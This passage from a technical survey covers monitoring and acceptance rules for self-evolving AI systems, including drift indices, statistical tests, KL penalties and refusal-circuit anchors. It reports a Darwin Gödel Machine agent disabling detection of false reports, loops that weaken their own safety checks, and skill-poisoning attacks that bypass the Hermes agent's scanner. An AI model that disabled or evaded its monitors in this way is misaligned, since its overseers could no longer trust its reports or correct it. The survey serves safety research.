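One method sends the single letter "x", requests one token and records the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. It does this ten times, collects another ten records later, and compares each token's average between the two sets. If two tokens averaged −0.40 and −1.20 before and −0.43 and −1.15 now, the average absolute difference is (0.03 + 0.05)/2 = 0.04. To test whether 0.04 is more than noise, the method repeatedly shuffles the 20 records into two random groups of ten and counts how often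 the difference between the groups is at least that large.

Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five models by fine-tuning them, adding noise to their weights or removing some weights. The table compares their method with two others. Accuracy is the chance that an altered model produces a larger test value than an unaltered one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
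|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing sampled responses | 0.670 | $146 |

The uncertainty ranges of the first two methods overlap, so the difference in cost is better established than the difference in accuracy. The method could often detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It was much worse at detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, because one LoRA step changed the model thousands of times less than an ordinary step did.

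The researchers also monitored 189 commercial services for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. No provider confirmed any of them, so nobody knows how many were real. The method needs access to token probabilities, which only 23% of the services that responded on one large platform provided. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed this requirement by using prompts for which two or more tokens are about equally likely to begin the output, so that a small change to the model can alter the output itself.

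This sensitivity helps little when the loop changes the weights every generation, because every generation would trigger the alarm. It is more useful for components that should stay fixed, such as the judge or the model inside an evolving harness. A probe sent directly to the model inside the harness would miss changes in the harness.

To estimate the KL divergence from the reference, a developer has the current version write responses, then calculates each response's log-probability under the current version and the reference. If these are −42 and −45, that response contributes 3 nats, and the estimate is the average over many responses. If only the harness has changed, the same model can score each response twice, once with the new harness's text and once with the old.

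The prompts used to test for drift should include tasks that aren't part of the loop. In Hoy and colleagues' experiments, training on math with evolution strategies changed a model's chemistry responses more than its math responses, which a monitor limited to math would have missed. Results for harmful requests should also be reported separately, because an average over many prompts can hide them. Researchers disagree about how well KL divergence predicts forgetting under evolution strategies.

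### Indices that combine several signals

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, combine four measures of difference from the initial model into a Goal Drift Index:

| Part | What it compares | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Meaning, using numerical representations of the responses | 0.38 |
| Distributional | The spread of recent responses | 0.29 |
| Structural | Length, number of lines, lists and code blocks | 0.21 |
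| Lexical | Word frequencies | 0.12 |

In one test of a drift index, Qwen3-8B attempted 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthful question answering. In each of up to 20 cycles, the model received feedback on its answer and tried to improve it. The average index was 0.320 for programming, 0.330 for mathematics and 0.354 for truthfulness, all below the alarm threshold of 0.44.

These averages are weak evidence that the safeguards limited drift. Sahoo and colleagues did not measure a run without safeguards and only state that one would probably drift more. A run also stops when it crosses the threshold, which helps keep the averages below it. The March 2026 paper is also inconsistent about its results, reporting in one place that 27.5% of tasks converged and in another that 91.5% did.

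The index can also be more sensitive to style than to danger. If every structural feature at least doubles, the structural part alone adds 0.21, nearly half the threshold, even if the meaning is the same. But if an agent adds one backup-deleting command to a long script, all four parts may barely change. Sahoo and colleagues therefore check explicit constraints separately. They recorded no violations in programming or mathematics but 170 in the truthfulness tasks, where the average drift index was below the threshold. More than half of the 170 were fabrications.

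The Agent Stability Index in *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) combines twelve measures, grouped into response consistency (weight 0.30), tool use (0.25), coordination between agents (0.25) and behavioural boundaries such as response length and human interventions (0.20). None of the measures covers refusals. A value of 1 means perfect stability, and the alarm goes off when the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions. If the index started at 1 and any two measures fell to zero while the others did not change, it would still be at least 0.80, too high to trigger the alarm.

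The January 2026 paper's results come from 847 simulated workflows. Task success falls from 87.3% to 50.6% when the simulated agents drift, but this depends on how Rath modelled them. The reported rise in human interventions, from 0.31 to 0.98 per task, is partly circular because the index used to classify agents as stable or drifted already includes interventions. The paper lists things to monitor but gives no evidence of how often real agents drift.

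### Change, harm and cause

Most detectors show only whether behaviour has changed. A developer who sees an alarm also needs to know whether the change is harmful and which edit caused it.

| Detector | Has behaviour changed? | Is the change harmful? | Which edit caused it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate compared with an ancestor | Yes, for the tested requests | Yes, if refusals fall | No |
| Betting test | Yes, for the scored behaviour | Only if the score measures harm and someone checks the direction | No |
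| Anchors for the judge | Yes, when combined with a test of the agent | Only if the score measures harm | Separates judge from system |
| Token probabilities | Yes, even for tiny changes | No | No |
| KL divergence outside the loop | Yes, for the chosen prompts | No | No |
| Goal Drift Index | Yes, mostly in form and meaning | No, this needs separate checks | No |
| Agent Stability Index | Yes, in principle | Partly, through errors and interventions | No |

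To find the cause, a developer has to experiment with saved versions. If a single edit caused a sudden and lasting loss, the developer can test the version halfway between the ancestor and the present, then keep halving the range that contains the loss, which takes about six comparisons for 50 generations. If the loss built up gradually, there may be no single edit to find. Comparison with non-evolving copies, which Das and colleagues used, can link a failure to self-evolution as a whole, but not to a particular edit.

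Removing a suspected edit and retesting is a useful check, but two edits may cause a failure only in combination. Removing either one would then prevent the failure, so each would look like the cause by itself.

Checking monitors separately can also hide a cause that their combined record would reveal. Darbari and colleagues give an example with two alarms and two possible faults. One fault sets off both alarms or neither, with equal probability. The other sets off exactly one alarm, with each equally likely. Each alarm goes off half the time under either fault, so neither alarm's record alone can show which fault occurred. Checking whether the alarms tend to go off together can distinguish the faults. Darbari and colleagues propose a benchmark for this kind of diagnosis but have not reported results from it.

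### When the monitor becomes part of the loop

A monitor becomes less reliable at warning of drift once its readings decide which versions survive. Suppose a loop accepts a child only if it refuses at least 48 of 50 harmful requests. A child with a true refusal rate of 90% passes about 11% of the time. If the loop tests ten such children and their results are independent, there is a 69% chance that at least one passes. Any child that passes has a recorded refusal rate of at least 96%, so the winner's curse inflates its safety score just as it inflates task scores.

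If the loop reuses the same 50 requests to test safety, it can select versions that refuse those requests but comply with others, so safety tests also need a held-out set. In SAHOO, the drift measurements help determine the next improvement prompt, so a low drift index is partly a result of optimizing for it.

A system that can rewrite its monitor may disable the warning instead of fixing the problem. Lin and colleagues argue that if a loop can modify its safety checks, it may weaken them when doing so raises the score. They do not measure how often this happens, but the Darwin Gödel Machine agent that disabled the detection of false reports is a clear case.

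Changes can also bypass an unaltered monitor. Lin and colleagues tested 40 attacks on Hermes, an open-source agent that turns its experience into new skills. Hermes does not run its security scanner on the skills it writes for itself, and all 40 attacks left lasting changes. On the route that does use the scanner, it blocked only one attack. A similar agent, OpenClaw, holds new skills until the user approves them, and none of the attacks got through. These were deliberate attacks, so the results do not give a rate for ordinary drift.

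## Rules for deciding which changes to keep

An acceptance rule is the test a child must pass before it replaces its parent, so it acts earlier than a monitor, which raises an alarm after a change has taken effect. One natural rule accepts any child that is better in some respect and not much worse in any other. Biostatisticians have studied what happens when a company applies this rule repeatedly, because regulators were considering something similar for medical software.

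### Updates that are acceptable one at a time

In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration proposed letting companies update approved diagnostic programs without a new review each time if they followed a protocol agreed in advance. The proposal did not specify how to judge an update under the protocol. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) compared several candidate rules in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*.

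The simulated programs decide whether a patient has a disease. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients that the program detects, and specificity is the share of healthy patients that it clears. An update is acceptable if neither measure falls by more than a margin, here 5 points, and at least one rises. The margin lets an update lose a little on one measure for a larger gain on the other.

In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by only 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated. If every update passes and sensitivity falls first, the program changes as follows.

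| Update | Sensitivity compared with original | Specificity compared with original | Acceptable next to previous version? | Acceptable next to original? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 | +1.25 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | −1.25 | −1.25 | Yes | No, worse on both |
| 3 | −3.75 | 0 | Yes | No, better on neither |
| 4 | −2.5 | −2.5 | Yes | No, worse on both |
| 20 | −12.5 | −12.5 | Yes | No, worse on both |

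This decline is called bio-creep, a term from drug trials, where each new drug can be almost as good as the last while the treatment slowly gets worse. In the simulation, it occurred consistently under the rule that compared each update only with the last approved version. Two other rules controlled it by requiring each update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. The second update in the table already fails that requirement.

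Comparing proposals only with the original also fails to protect later gains. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. A rule that compared proposals only with the original did about as badly as approving everything, because a program that had lost much of its progress could still be acceptable next to its first version. Comparing proposals with all approved versions protects later gains too. However, the rule that compared them only with the last version achieved the best average performance in this simulation, which Feng and colleagues attribute to its more lenient statistical threshold than those of the two stricter rules.

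The share of harmful requests an agent refuses can creep down in the same way. If a loop accepts any child that scores higher than its parent and has a refusal rate at most one percentage point lower, the rate can fall by up to a point each generation. If the loop instead compares each child with the accepted ancestor that had the highest refusal rate, the rate can never be more than one point below that ancestor's, apart from measurement error.

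### An error budget for an endless series

When a loop tests many changes, a few useless ones will pass by chance. A developer who wants at most a 5% chance of accepting even one useless change in the whole run has to divide that 5% among the tests.

Equal shares don't work when nobody knows how many tests there will be. The shares can instead shrink in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of the test:

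α_t = 0.05 · (6/π²) / t²

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so the shares never add up to more than 5%, however long the loop runs. The first test gets about 3.0% and the tenth about 0.03%. The chance of at least one mistake is never greater than the sum of the separate chances, so the limit holds even if the tests depend on one another.

The betting method that Richter and colleagues used to detect drift also works for deciding whether to accept a child. Parent and child attempt the same tasks, and only tasks where exactly one of them succeeds count. For each of these, the imaginary gambler now bets half of the current wealth on the child, which multiplies the wealth by 1.5 if the child succeeded and by 0.5 if the parent did. The loop can again check the wealth after every task, and it accepts the child once the wealth has grown from 1 to 20.

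At the 5% level, the wealth must reach 20. Seven straight wins bring it to 17.1 and eight bring it to 25.6, so eight are enough. With one loss, the child needs ten wins. Under the shrinking budget, the required wealth is 1/α_t.

| Test | Share of the error budget | Wealth required | Straight wins required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 33 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.76% | 132 | 13 |
| 10 | 0.030% | 3,290 | 20 |
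| 100 | 0.00030% | 329,000 | 32 |

The required number of wins grows slowly because wealth multiplies with every win. But real children also lose some tasks, and with a half stake each loss halves the wealth. The wealth tends to grow only if the child wins more than 63% of the tasks on which the two differ. After 60 wins and 40 losses, the wealth would be down to 0.03, although an ordinary test planned for exactly 100 such tasks would accept the child (p = 0.028). With smaller stakes, the test can detect smaller advantages but takes longer to detect large ones.

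### What the half-stake test achieved

*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) uses the half-stake test with a threshold of 20 for each child. The guarantee covers one decision at a time and does not limit the number of mistakes in a whole run.

Shawn ran loops that edited the instructions given to small Qwen2.5 models for school-level math problems. The selection set had 40 problems, and a separate set of 120 measured the true effect of each accepted change. In one group of runs, the starting instructions contained a harmful sentence that an edit could remove. In the other, no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied randomly. "Greedy" means accepting any child with a higher score.

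| Model and situation | Greedy: changes accepted | Greedy: change in accuracy | PACE: changes accepted | PACE: change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, harmful sentence | 3.4 | +57 points | 1.0 | +57 points |
| 3B, harmful sentence | 3.0 | +54 points | 1.0 | +74 points |
| 0.5B, no large gain available | 20.7 | −5 points | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1.5B, no large gain available | 15.3 | −3 points | 0.3 | −1 point |
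| 3B, no large gain available | 13.3 | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |

PACE clearly prevented many pointless changes. Its effect on accuracy is less certain, because each row averages only three or five runs, and Shawn treats the 20-point difference for the 3B model as within the noise. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems did about as well as PACE in both groups. Most of the benefit therefore came from requiring stronger evidence rather than from being able to stop at any time, although early stopping saved about 18% of evaluations compared with greedy acceptance.

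The planted improvement was also unusually easy to detect. If each of the 40 problems counts once, PACE can accept a change only if it leads by at least eight problems, or 20 points. When Shawn made the harmful sentence milder, so that removing it was worth only about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points on average and greedy acceptance gained 18. Detecting improvements of one or two points in a mature loop would require a far larger test set.

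### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires with a statistical test and add an error budget for the entire run. Each attempt to change the system follows a fixed procedure:

1. The loop chooses a child and freezes it, along with the parent, the scoring method and the rule for drawing test tasks.
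2. It reserves a share of the error budget before seeing any results. A failed attempt uses up its share too.
3. It compares parent and child on newly drawn tasks and accepts the child only if the evidence passes the threshold for that share.
4. It continues from the version it kept.

The objective is the expected score on a fixed distribution of tasks. Wu and colleagues prove that the chance of ever accepting a child that does not improve this score stays within the budget. With a budget of 5%, for example, there is at least a 95% chance that every accepted version is better than the one before it. In that case, bio-creep can't occur in this score, because there are no small losses to add up over successive steps, as there could be if the rule accepted versions that were "not much worse".

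The guarantee doesn't cover anything outside the score, such as the refusal rate of an agent scored only on coding. An improved average can also hide a rare catastrophic failure. The loop must have no way to alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of the budget. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the system will improve, since a loop that rejects every change satisfies it.

Wu and colleagues first tested the Statistical Gödel Machine on a small numerical problem in which they knew the exact effect of every change. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. When the loop accepted children after a quick comparison on eight tasks, 76.5% of runs accepted at least one change that did not help. With the Statistical Gödel Machine, no run did, and the final success rate was 77.7% instead of 75.8%, but the method took 8.9 times as many comparisons. Testing each child at the 5% level,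 without a shared error budget, also avoided accepting unhelpful changes, used fewer comparisons than the Statistical Gödel Machine and ended with a slightly higher success rate.

In a second set of simulations, the shared budget lowered the share of runs with a mistaken acceptance from 3.4–4.0% to 0.15–0.20%. Nearly all the mistakes it prevented were acceptances of changes with no effect rather than harmful ones. Final performance was lower than with separate 5% tests in all four settings, because the stricter thresholds also rejected useful changes. One small but real improvement had a 28.7% chance of acceptance at the 5% level and a 4.6% chance at the stricter level of the tenth test. At that stricter level, even the best possible test with the same 512 observations would have accepted it at most 14.6% of the time.

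The procedure was also run on a real image classifier. The first candidate was right where its parent was wrong in 3,941 of 25,000 comparisons and wrong where its parent was right in 954, so the loop accepted it. The next candidate had scored 0.4 points better during development, but the corresponding counts were 401 and 405, so the loop rejected it. Two decisions can show that the procedure works in practice, but they are too few to estimate how often it makes mistakes.

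A budget for mistakes over an unlimited run eventually stops progress if the evidence per attempt stays limited. Wu and colleagues prove that, under a precise version of this condition, the expected total number of accepted changes is finite. Feng and colleagues had already described this problem, which statisticians call alpha-death. One of their rules avoids it by limiting mistakes only within the latest 15 rounds, so the budget used by older tests becomes available again. Another releases more budget whenever a new version proves better than an earlier benchmark. Both rules let useful updates continue, but neither limits the total number of mistakes over an unlimited run. The alternative is to make the tests larger as the loop goes on.

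### When a change alters the tasks it will face

All these guarantees apply to the distribution of tasks in the test. An accepted change can alter that distribution, as in the endogenous drift that Darbari and colleagues describe.

Suppose a support agent's test consists of 90% billing questions and 10% technical ones. The parent solves 75% of the billing questions and 50% of the technical ones, while the child solves 80% and 40%. The child's overall rate is 76%, compared with 72.5% for the parent, so the loop will accept the child if the test is large enough. If the child then attracts enough technical questions to make them half the total, it solves 60% overall, while the parent would have solved 62.5%. The parent is therefore the better choice for the new mix, even though the test correctly measured performance on the old one.

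Wu and colleagues say that a change in the distribution or the evaluator requires a new argument for the test's validity. Dividing the run into periods with separate budgets is not enough. Feng and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about medical software. If the ranking of versions changes often, data from earlier patients are of little use for predicting which version will be better for later ones, and it becomes difficult even to define a bad approval.

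Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, proposes a correction. The system, called SEA, keeps the language model frozen and runs the old and new harness on the same tasks. Its acceptance rule is

lower limit on the gain − ε · W₁ ≥ −tolerance

The lower limit comes from a test that the loop may check at any time, with a shrinking error budget based on the Statistical Gödel Machine. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance between the two harnesses' reward distributions, roughly the average amount rewards would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The constant ε measures how strongly a change in the agent affects the tasks it later receives. If the lower limit is 6 points, W₁ is 10 points and ε is 0.2, the corrected gain is 4 points.

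The rule's weak point is ε, because setting it requires knowing in advance how strongly users and surroundings will react. The rule is also useless when ε is 1 or more, because W₁ is never smaller than the difference between the average rewards, so the correction cancels any gain. A tolerance above zero allows a small loss at each step, which brings back the risk of bio-creep.

Sengupta states that the statistical components come from published results, but that combining them in a closed loop has not been proven safe. The July 2026 paper reports that, in single runs, one strong model solved four more of 52 programming tasks with SEA's mechanisms than without them, and another solved five more. These results are not evidence for the acceptance rule, because Sengupta left it out of the live programming runs to save time.

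### Strict rules in complete runs

Hu and Tang asked whether better decisions about single changes add up to better loops. Besides greedy acceptance, their planned runs included three stricter rules:

- An exact paired test at the 5% level.
- Select-then-confirm, which picks the best child on one half of the items and accepts it only if it also beats the parent on the other half.
- A calibrated threshold, which uses results from a pilot run to estimate how good a typical rewrite is.

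The calibrated rule follows from their model of luck and merit. In its simplest form, the loop should accept the top-scoring child only if its measured gain exceeds

−μ · e² / s²

where μ is the average true effect of a rewrite, s is the standard deviation of those effects, and e is the standard deviation of the measurement error. Take rewrites that lower accuracy by 5 points on average, with s at 2 points and the noise levels from the earlier example. The threshold is then 39 points with 16 test items and 2.4 points with 256. An ordinary 5% threshold would be about 9 points with 16 items, regardless of whether most rewrites were good or bad.

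The calibrated rule should be best for a single decision if its estimates are right. But over complete runs with 16 items, neither the calibrated rule nor select-then-confirm beat greedy acceptance. The table pools eight pairs of runs from each of four model-task combinations.

| Rule | Held-out gain compared with greedy | Runs that beat greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated threshold | −2.1 ± 1.1 points | 10 of 32 |
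| Select-then-confirm | −1.6 ± 1.2 points | 9 of 32 |

Neither average difference is statistically significant, so the rules may be no worse than greedy acceptance, but the results give no evidence that they are better. On TREC, the exact test lost most of the gain that greedy acceptance had achieved, 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one.

With 16 items, the exact test accepts a child only if it wins at least five items and loses none, a lead of at least 31 percentage points. This rule rejects many useful early rewrites. It also had little damage to prevent, because the planned greedy runs did not decline steadily. Lock-in on reused items may already make greedy acceptance stricter than it looks.

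The tests also lose their formal guarantees in this kind of loop. The 5% limit applies to one child that the loop chose without using the test results. If the loop picks the best of four useless children, the chance of a mistaken acceptance can approach 20%. Reusing the same items in later generations also breaks the guarantee, because those items have already influenced which parent survived. Wu and colleagues' procedure avoids both problems by collecting new test results after freezing the child, but many loops don't have enough fresh tasks for that.

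Shawn's more favourable results come from conditions where the available improvement was either very large or absent, and a strict rule does well in both cases. In Hu and Tang's runs, many useful changes were too small for a strict rule to detect. Their planned runs did not include PACE, but on 16 items it would need eight straight wins to accept a change, which is even stricter than the exact test.

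All these experiments measured accuracy, so they don't settle which rule is best for safety. A developer may accept slower progress to lower the risk of losing refusals, but this requires testing refusals separately. A loop needs about 1,470 harmful prompts for each version to show that a refusal rate of 95% has not fallen by 2 points or more, with a 5% error rate and an 80% chance of passing an unchanged child.

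### Limits on what a loop can learn and verify

A change can pass a test and still make later learning less reliable, by giving the system more ways to fit its data. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study PAC learnability, the guarantee that with enough examples, a learner will probably come close to the best rule in its family, whatever distribution the examples come from. They prove that this guarantee still holds after self-modification if and only if the whole family of models that the system can reach stays bounded in capacity.

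Capacity here can mean the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a model family can label in every possible way. Suppose a learner separates two classes of points on a line with a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 3 can produce any labelling of four points, and one of degree 99 can do so for 100 points. If the learner raises the degree whenever this improves its fit, it can eventually match 100 training labels perfectly even if they are random, so a perfect score is no evidence that it will label new points correctly.

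The proposed safeguard keeps a change only if it improves the score on separate validation data by a set margin and the new family stays below a capacity limit that depends on the amount of training data. The theorem assumes independent examples from a fixed distribution, so it doesn't cover a loop that changes its own tasks.

The result also concerns the worst case, so a system that loses the guarantee may still learn. Large neural networks often work well on new data despite having far more capacity than such guarantees allow. A system can also satisfy the condition without getting a useful guarantee. For example, a limit of 10 kilobytes on a harness around a fixed, deterministic model allows fewer than 2^80,001 versions, which caps the VC dimension at 80,000. That cap is far too high to give a useful guarantee for a loop with a few hundred tasks.

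Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) apply the idea to human correction in a later position paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*. They argue that a system can keep behaving well while changes to its learning process make it less responsive to new feedback. An acceptance rule would then also need to test whether a child still learns from corrections.

Verification sets a limit of its own. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, separate the tasks that the parent fails from those it solves. If Z is the parent's failure rate, then

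true gain ≥ L − (1 − Z) · δ

where L is the contribution to the overall gain from tasks the parent fails, and δ is the largest average change that the rule allows on tasks the parent solves. Suppose the parent fails 20% of tasks and the child solves 30% of those, so L is 6 points. An allowed change of 5 points on the other tasks could cost up to 4 points overall, which leaves a guaranteed gain of 2 points before measurement error.

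As the parent improves, fewer failures remain to pay for that possible loss. The rule can't verify any further improvement once the parent's expected score reaches

1 − (1 − Z) · δ − total measurement error.

If the score is the share of tasks solved, and δ and the measurement error are each 5 points, this ceiling is about 90%. The ceiling limits only what the rule can verify, so better versions may still exist. Cai and colleagues show that a second rule can exceed it by subtracting each child's measured loss instead of the largest loss allowed.

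The second rule still needs more precise measurements as the remaining gains shrink. Cai and colleagues prove that for any reliable rule, the worst-case number of evaluations grows at least in proportion to 1/u, where u is the gap to a perfect score. The proven minimum is only 20 runs when Z is 20% and u is 0.1%, so the theorem describes how the number of evaluations grows but doesn't predict how many will be needed in practice. It also assumes that the failure rate stays fixed while the score approaches its maximum, which is possible only if failed tasks earn partial credit.

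The number of tasks needed grows in the same way when each task is scored pass or fail. By a standard sample-size calculation, showing that a child has halved its parent's failure rate from 10% to 5% takes about 340 tasks per version, at the same error rate and chance of detection as before. Showing a drop from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,700.

Cai and colleagues also tested whether their rule overlooks good changes. They used three methods to generate 288 harness changes for data-science programming tasks. When they ran the candidates again on separate tasks, between 26% and 39% from each method appeared to meet the target for improvement without too much change elsewhere, though the uncertainty ranges run from 3% to 65%. The original validation, with 48 tasks in each of four settings, had accepted two of the 288. For one rejected change, the repeated runs support a real gain of at least 5.6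 points on the separate tasks. During validation, its estimated contribution on failed tasks had been 14.6 points, but with so few tasks the lower limit was 3.8, below the 5 points the rule required.

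## Ways to keep a system close to a reference

An acceptance rule can reject a harmful change only if the harm shows up in its tests. Other methods limit how far the system can move. Two were mentioned earlier: mixing reference data into every round of training, and using larger populations or smaller steps in evolution strategies. The methods in this section limit changes to something more specific, such as the distribution of a model's responses or the internal features that produce its refusals.

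### A penalty on distance

The usual way to keep a model's responses near a reference is to subtract a penalty from the reward, as RLHF does. Training then looks for the distribution p that maximizes

J(p) = E_p[r(x)] − β · D(p‖p_ref)

where r(x) is the reward of response x, D is the KL divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best p, define

p*(x) = p_ref(x) · e^{r(x)/β} / Z

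where Z is the average of e^{r/β} under the reference, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for p_ref and substituting it into the divergence gives

J(p) = β · ln Z − β · D(p‖p*).

The first term doesn't depend on p, and the divergence in the second is never negative, so J is highest when p = p*. The optimum is therefore the reference distribution with each probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

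How much this restrains a model depends heavily on β. If one response's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, the optimal model multiplies the reference model's odds of producing it rather than the other by 1.1 when β is 1, by 2.7 when β is 0.1 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.01.

The penalty also limits the total distance from the reference. The reference has a penalty of zero, so any version with a higher J must have gained more reward than it lost to the penalty. Its divergence is therefore less than its gain in reward divided by β. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a β of 0.1, the divergence is at most 10 nats, however long training continues.

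### Which version to use as the anchor

This limit holds only if p_ref stays the same. Many loops start each generation from the latest survivor, and a developer might measure the penalty from that survivor too. Each generation then multiplies the probabilities by e^{r/β} again, as in repeated selection, so the effective penalty coefficient after t generations is β/t.

The earlier example shows the difference. It has three behaviours, with starting shares of 90%, 9% and 1% and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The results below are for β = 1 and full optimization in every generation.

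| Generation | KL from parent, anchor = parent | KL from ancestor, anchor = parent | KL from ancestor, anchor = ancestor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 2.49 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 3.67 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 4.22 | 0.12 |

No generation is more than about 0.3 nats from its parent, and the five steps add up to 0.91 nats, but the final version is 4.22 nats from the ancestor. The KL divergence across several steps can exceed the sum of the divergences at each step. In this example, the divergence from the ancestor can't exceed 4.6 nats, but it has no upper limit for a trait that can vary without bound. Suppose the trait is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and each generation raises its mean by 0.1. Every child is then 0.1²/2 = 0.005 nats from its parent, but after 50 generations the mean has moved by 5, and the divergence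 from the ancestor is 5²/2 = 12.5 nats.

The fixed anchor limits performance. In the example, average reward stops at 0.32, while the loop with a moving anchor reaches 1.94. A compromise is to move the anchor only to a version that has passed the full set of safety tests. This limits drift since the last fully tested version, but not total drift.

A penalty for diverging from a fixed model can miss the behaviour that matters, because it is computed only on the training prompts. It can also be too weak. In *SafeEvolve*, Mao, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained two small agents for 200 steps using GRPO with a KL penalty, as a comparison for their own method. The reward favoured declining harmful requests, but the agents' harm scores on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks, rose from 56.5 to 63.8 and from 35.0 to 57.1. The second agent also became much better at harmless tasks, so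 part of the rise in its harm score may reflect greater skill. There was no run without the penalty, so we can't tell how much drift the penalty prevented.

The choice of training method can keep a model closer to its starting point even without a stronger penalty. Shao and colleagues collected the correct solutions that a 7B coding model wrote during Absolute Zero's self-training, then trained the original model to imitate them. This lowered its share of safe responses from 70.5% to 52.3%, while Absolute Zero's reinforcement learning lowered it to 63.5%. The result fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning tends to reach solutions near the starting model, but it is a single comparison.

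A loop might be able to weaken the penalty by lowering its coefficient, β, if it includes an agent that chooses its own training settings or rewrites the training code. A model that only produces answers has no access to β.

### A budget for each self-edit

A budget sets a maximum distance instead of charging for every bit of movement. Hoy and Celik (2025), in *STABLE*, added one to SEAL, whose model gradually forgot earlier passages as it trained on its own notes about new ones. Each self-edit produces a LoRA update, and a gate checks it before merging it into the model. The developer chooses one of three measures:

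- Accuracy: the fall in the share of correct answers to questions about earlier passages.
- Confidence: the increase in bits per token when the model scores its own answers. An increase of 0.08 bits means that it gives each token about 95% of its former probability, on average.
- KL divergence: the distance between the model's answers before and after the update, in bits per token (1 bit is 0.69 nats).

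If an update exceeds the budget, the gate scales it down by the largest factor below 1 that fits. If even a tenth of the update exceeds the budget, the gate rejects the whole update.

Hoy and Celik tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with sequences of eight passages, running each setting 12 times. The gain in the table is the final model's accuracy on the eight passages minus the original model's.

| Measure | Budget per edit | Average gain | Final KL from original (bits per token) |
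|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 7 points | +5.0 points | 1.39 |
| Accuracy | 10 points | +4.1 points | 1.46 |
| Confidence | 0.08 bits | +2.7 points | 1.35 |
| Confidence | 0.06 bits | +1.8 points | 1.84 |
| KL divergence | 0.7 bits | +1.9 points | 1.56 |
| KL divergence | 0.5 bits | −2.5 points | 1.46 |

Hoy and Celik's best result, which they describe as a cumulative improvement of 40%, is the sum of eight separate gains that average 5 points. By a rough calculation from their standard errors, the uncertainty in that average is 3 to 4 points, so the 12 runs do not firmly establish which measure is best.

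The KL gate uses a moving anchor: it limits each edit's distance from the model just before it, so drift can accumulate across edits. With a budget of 0.7 bits per edit, the gate accepted 60 of 84 updates in full, shrank 15 and rejected 9, but the final model was 1.56 bits from the original. The first edit was not gated because there were no earlier passages to test. Tightening the budget to 0.5 bits reduced the total distance only slightly, to 1.46 bits, and the average gain became a loss.

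The accuracy gate with the 7-point budget shrank 41 of 84 updates and rejected none. It produced a higher average gain at a similar KL divergence, so which knowledge an update damages may matter more than how far the update moves the model. However, the gate would miss a loss of refusals unless the developer added harmful requests to its questions.

The experiment also lacks the most important comparison, a run of the same sequences without the gate. It shows that gated models can learn eight passages in a row, but not that the gate reduced forgetting. The model writes the training text and a separate program applies the gate, so the loop does not edit the gate. Each update that exceeds its budget requires up to five more evaluations.

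### Protecting the features behind refusals

A limit on all of a model's responses also restrains useful changes. Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, instead try to hold only the parts of the model that produce refusals. They find these parts in three steps:

1. For each layer, a separately trained network called a transcoder breaks the activity down into many features, few of which are active at once.
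2. Each feature receives a score on every harmful prompt: its activation multiplied by how fast the log-probability of a refusal rises with that activation. An activation of 2 and a slope of 0.3 give a score of 0.6.
3. The method keeps features with a high average score in all three of the prompt collections used, which contain 1,429 prompts in total.

The selected features make up 1.2% to 1.8% of the total, and Liu and colleagues call them the safety circuit. To test its role, they changed its activations while the model answered 520 other harmful requests. Setting them to zero lowered one Llama model's refusal rate from 96.2% to 48.7%, while changing a random set of features of the same size had no consistent effect. The circuit contributes to refusals, but it can't be the whole mechanism, because about half of the refusals remained without it.

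During self-training, the method penalizes changes in the circuit's activations on a sample of prompts. Under one approximation in the paper, the penalty for a feature is (a − a_0)² / (2σ²), where a is the current activation, a_0 is the original activation and σ is the assumed spread. The reference is the original model throughout training, and features outside the circuit are free to change.

Liu and colleagues applied this penalty to two self-training methods, Absolute Zero and EVOL-RL, which uses GRPO. Without the penalty, the refusal rates of three small models trained with EVOL-RL for 500 steps fell from 96–99% to 70–75%. With it, their refusal rates stayed above 95%. A safety reward model, which penalized unsafe outputs directly, prevented only part of the drop and reduced the gain in capability. They also tested a larger model and a longer run.

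| Model and length of run | Refusal rate, no penalty | Refusal rate, with penalty | Capability, no penalty | Capability, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 500 steps | 69.9% | 98.5% | 64.7% | 64.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 5,000 steps | 61.2% | 95.8% | 45.8% | 45.4% |

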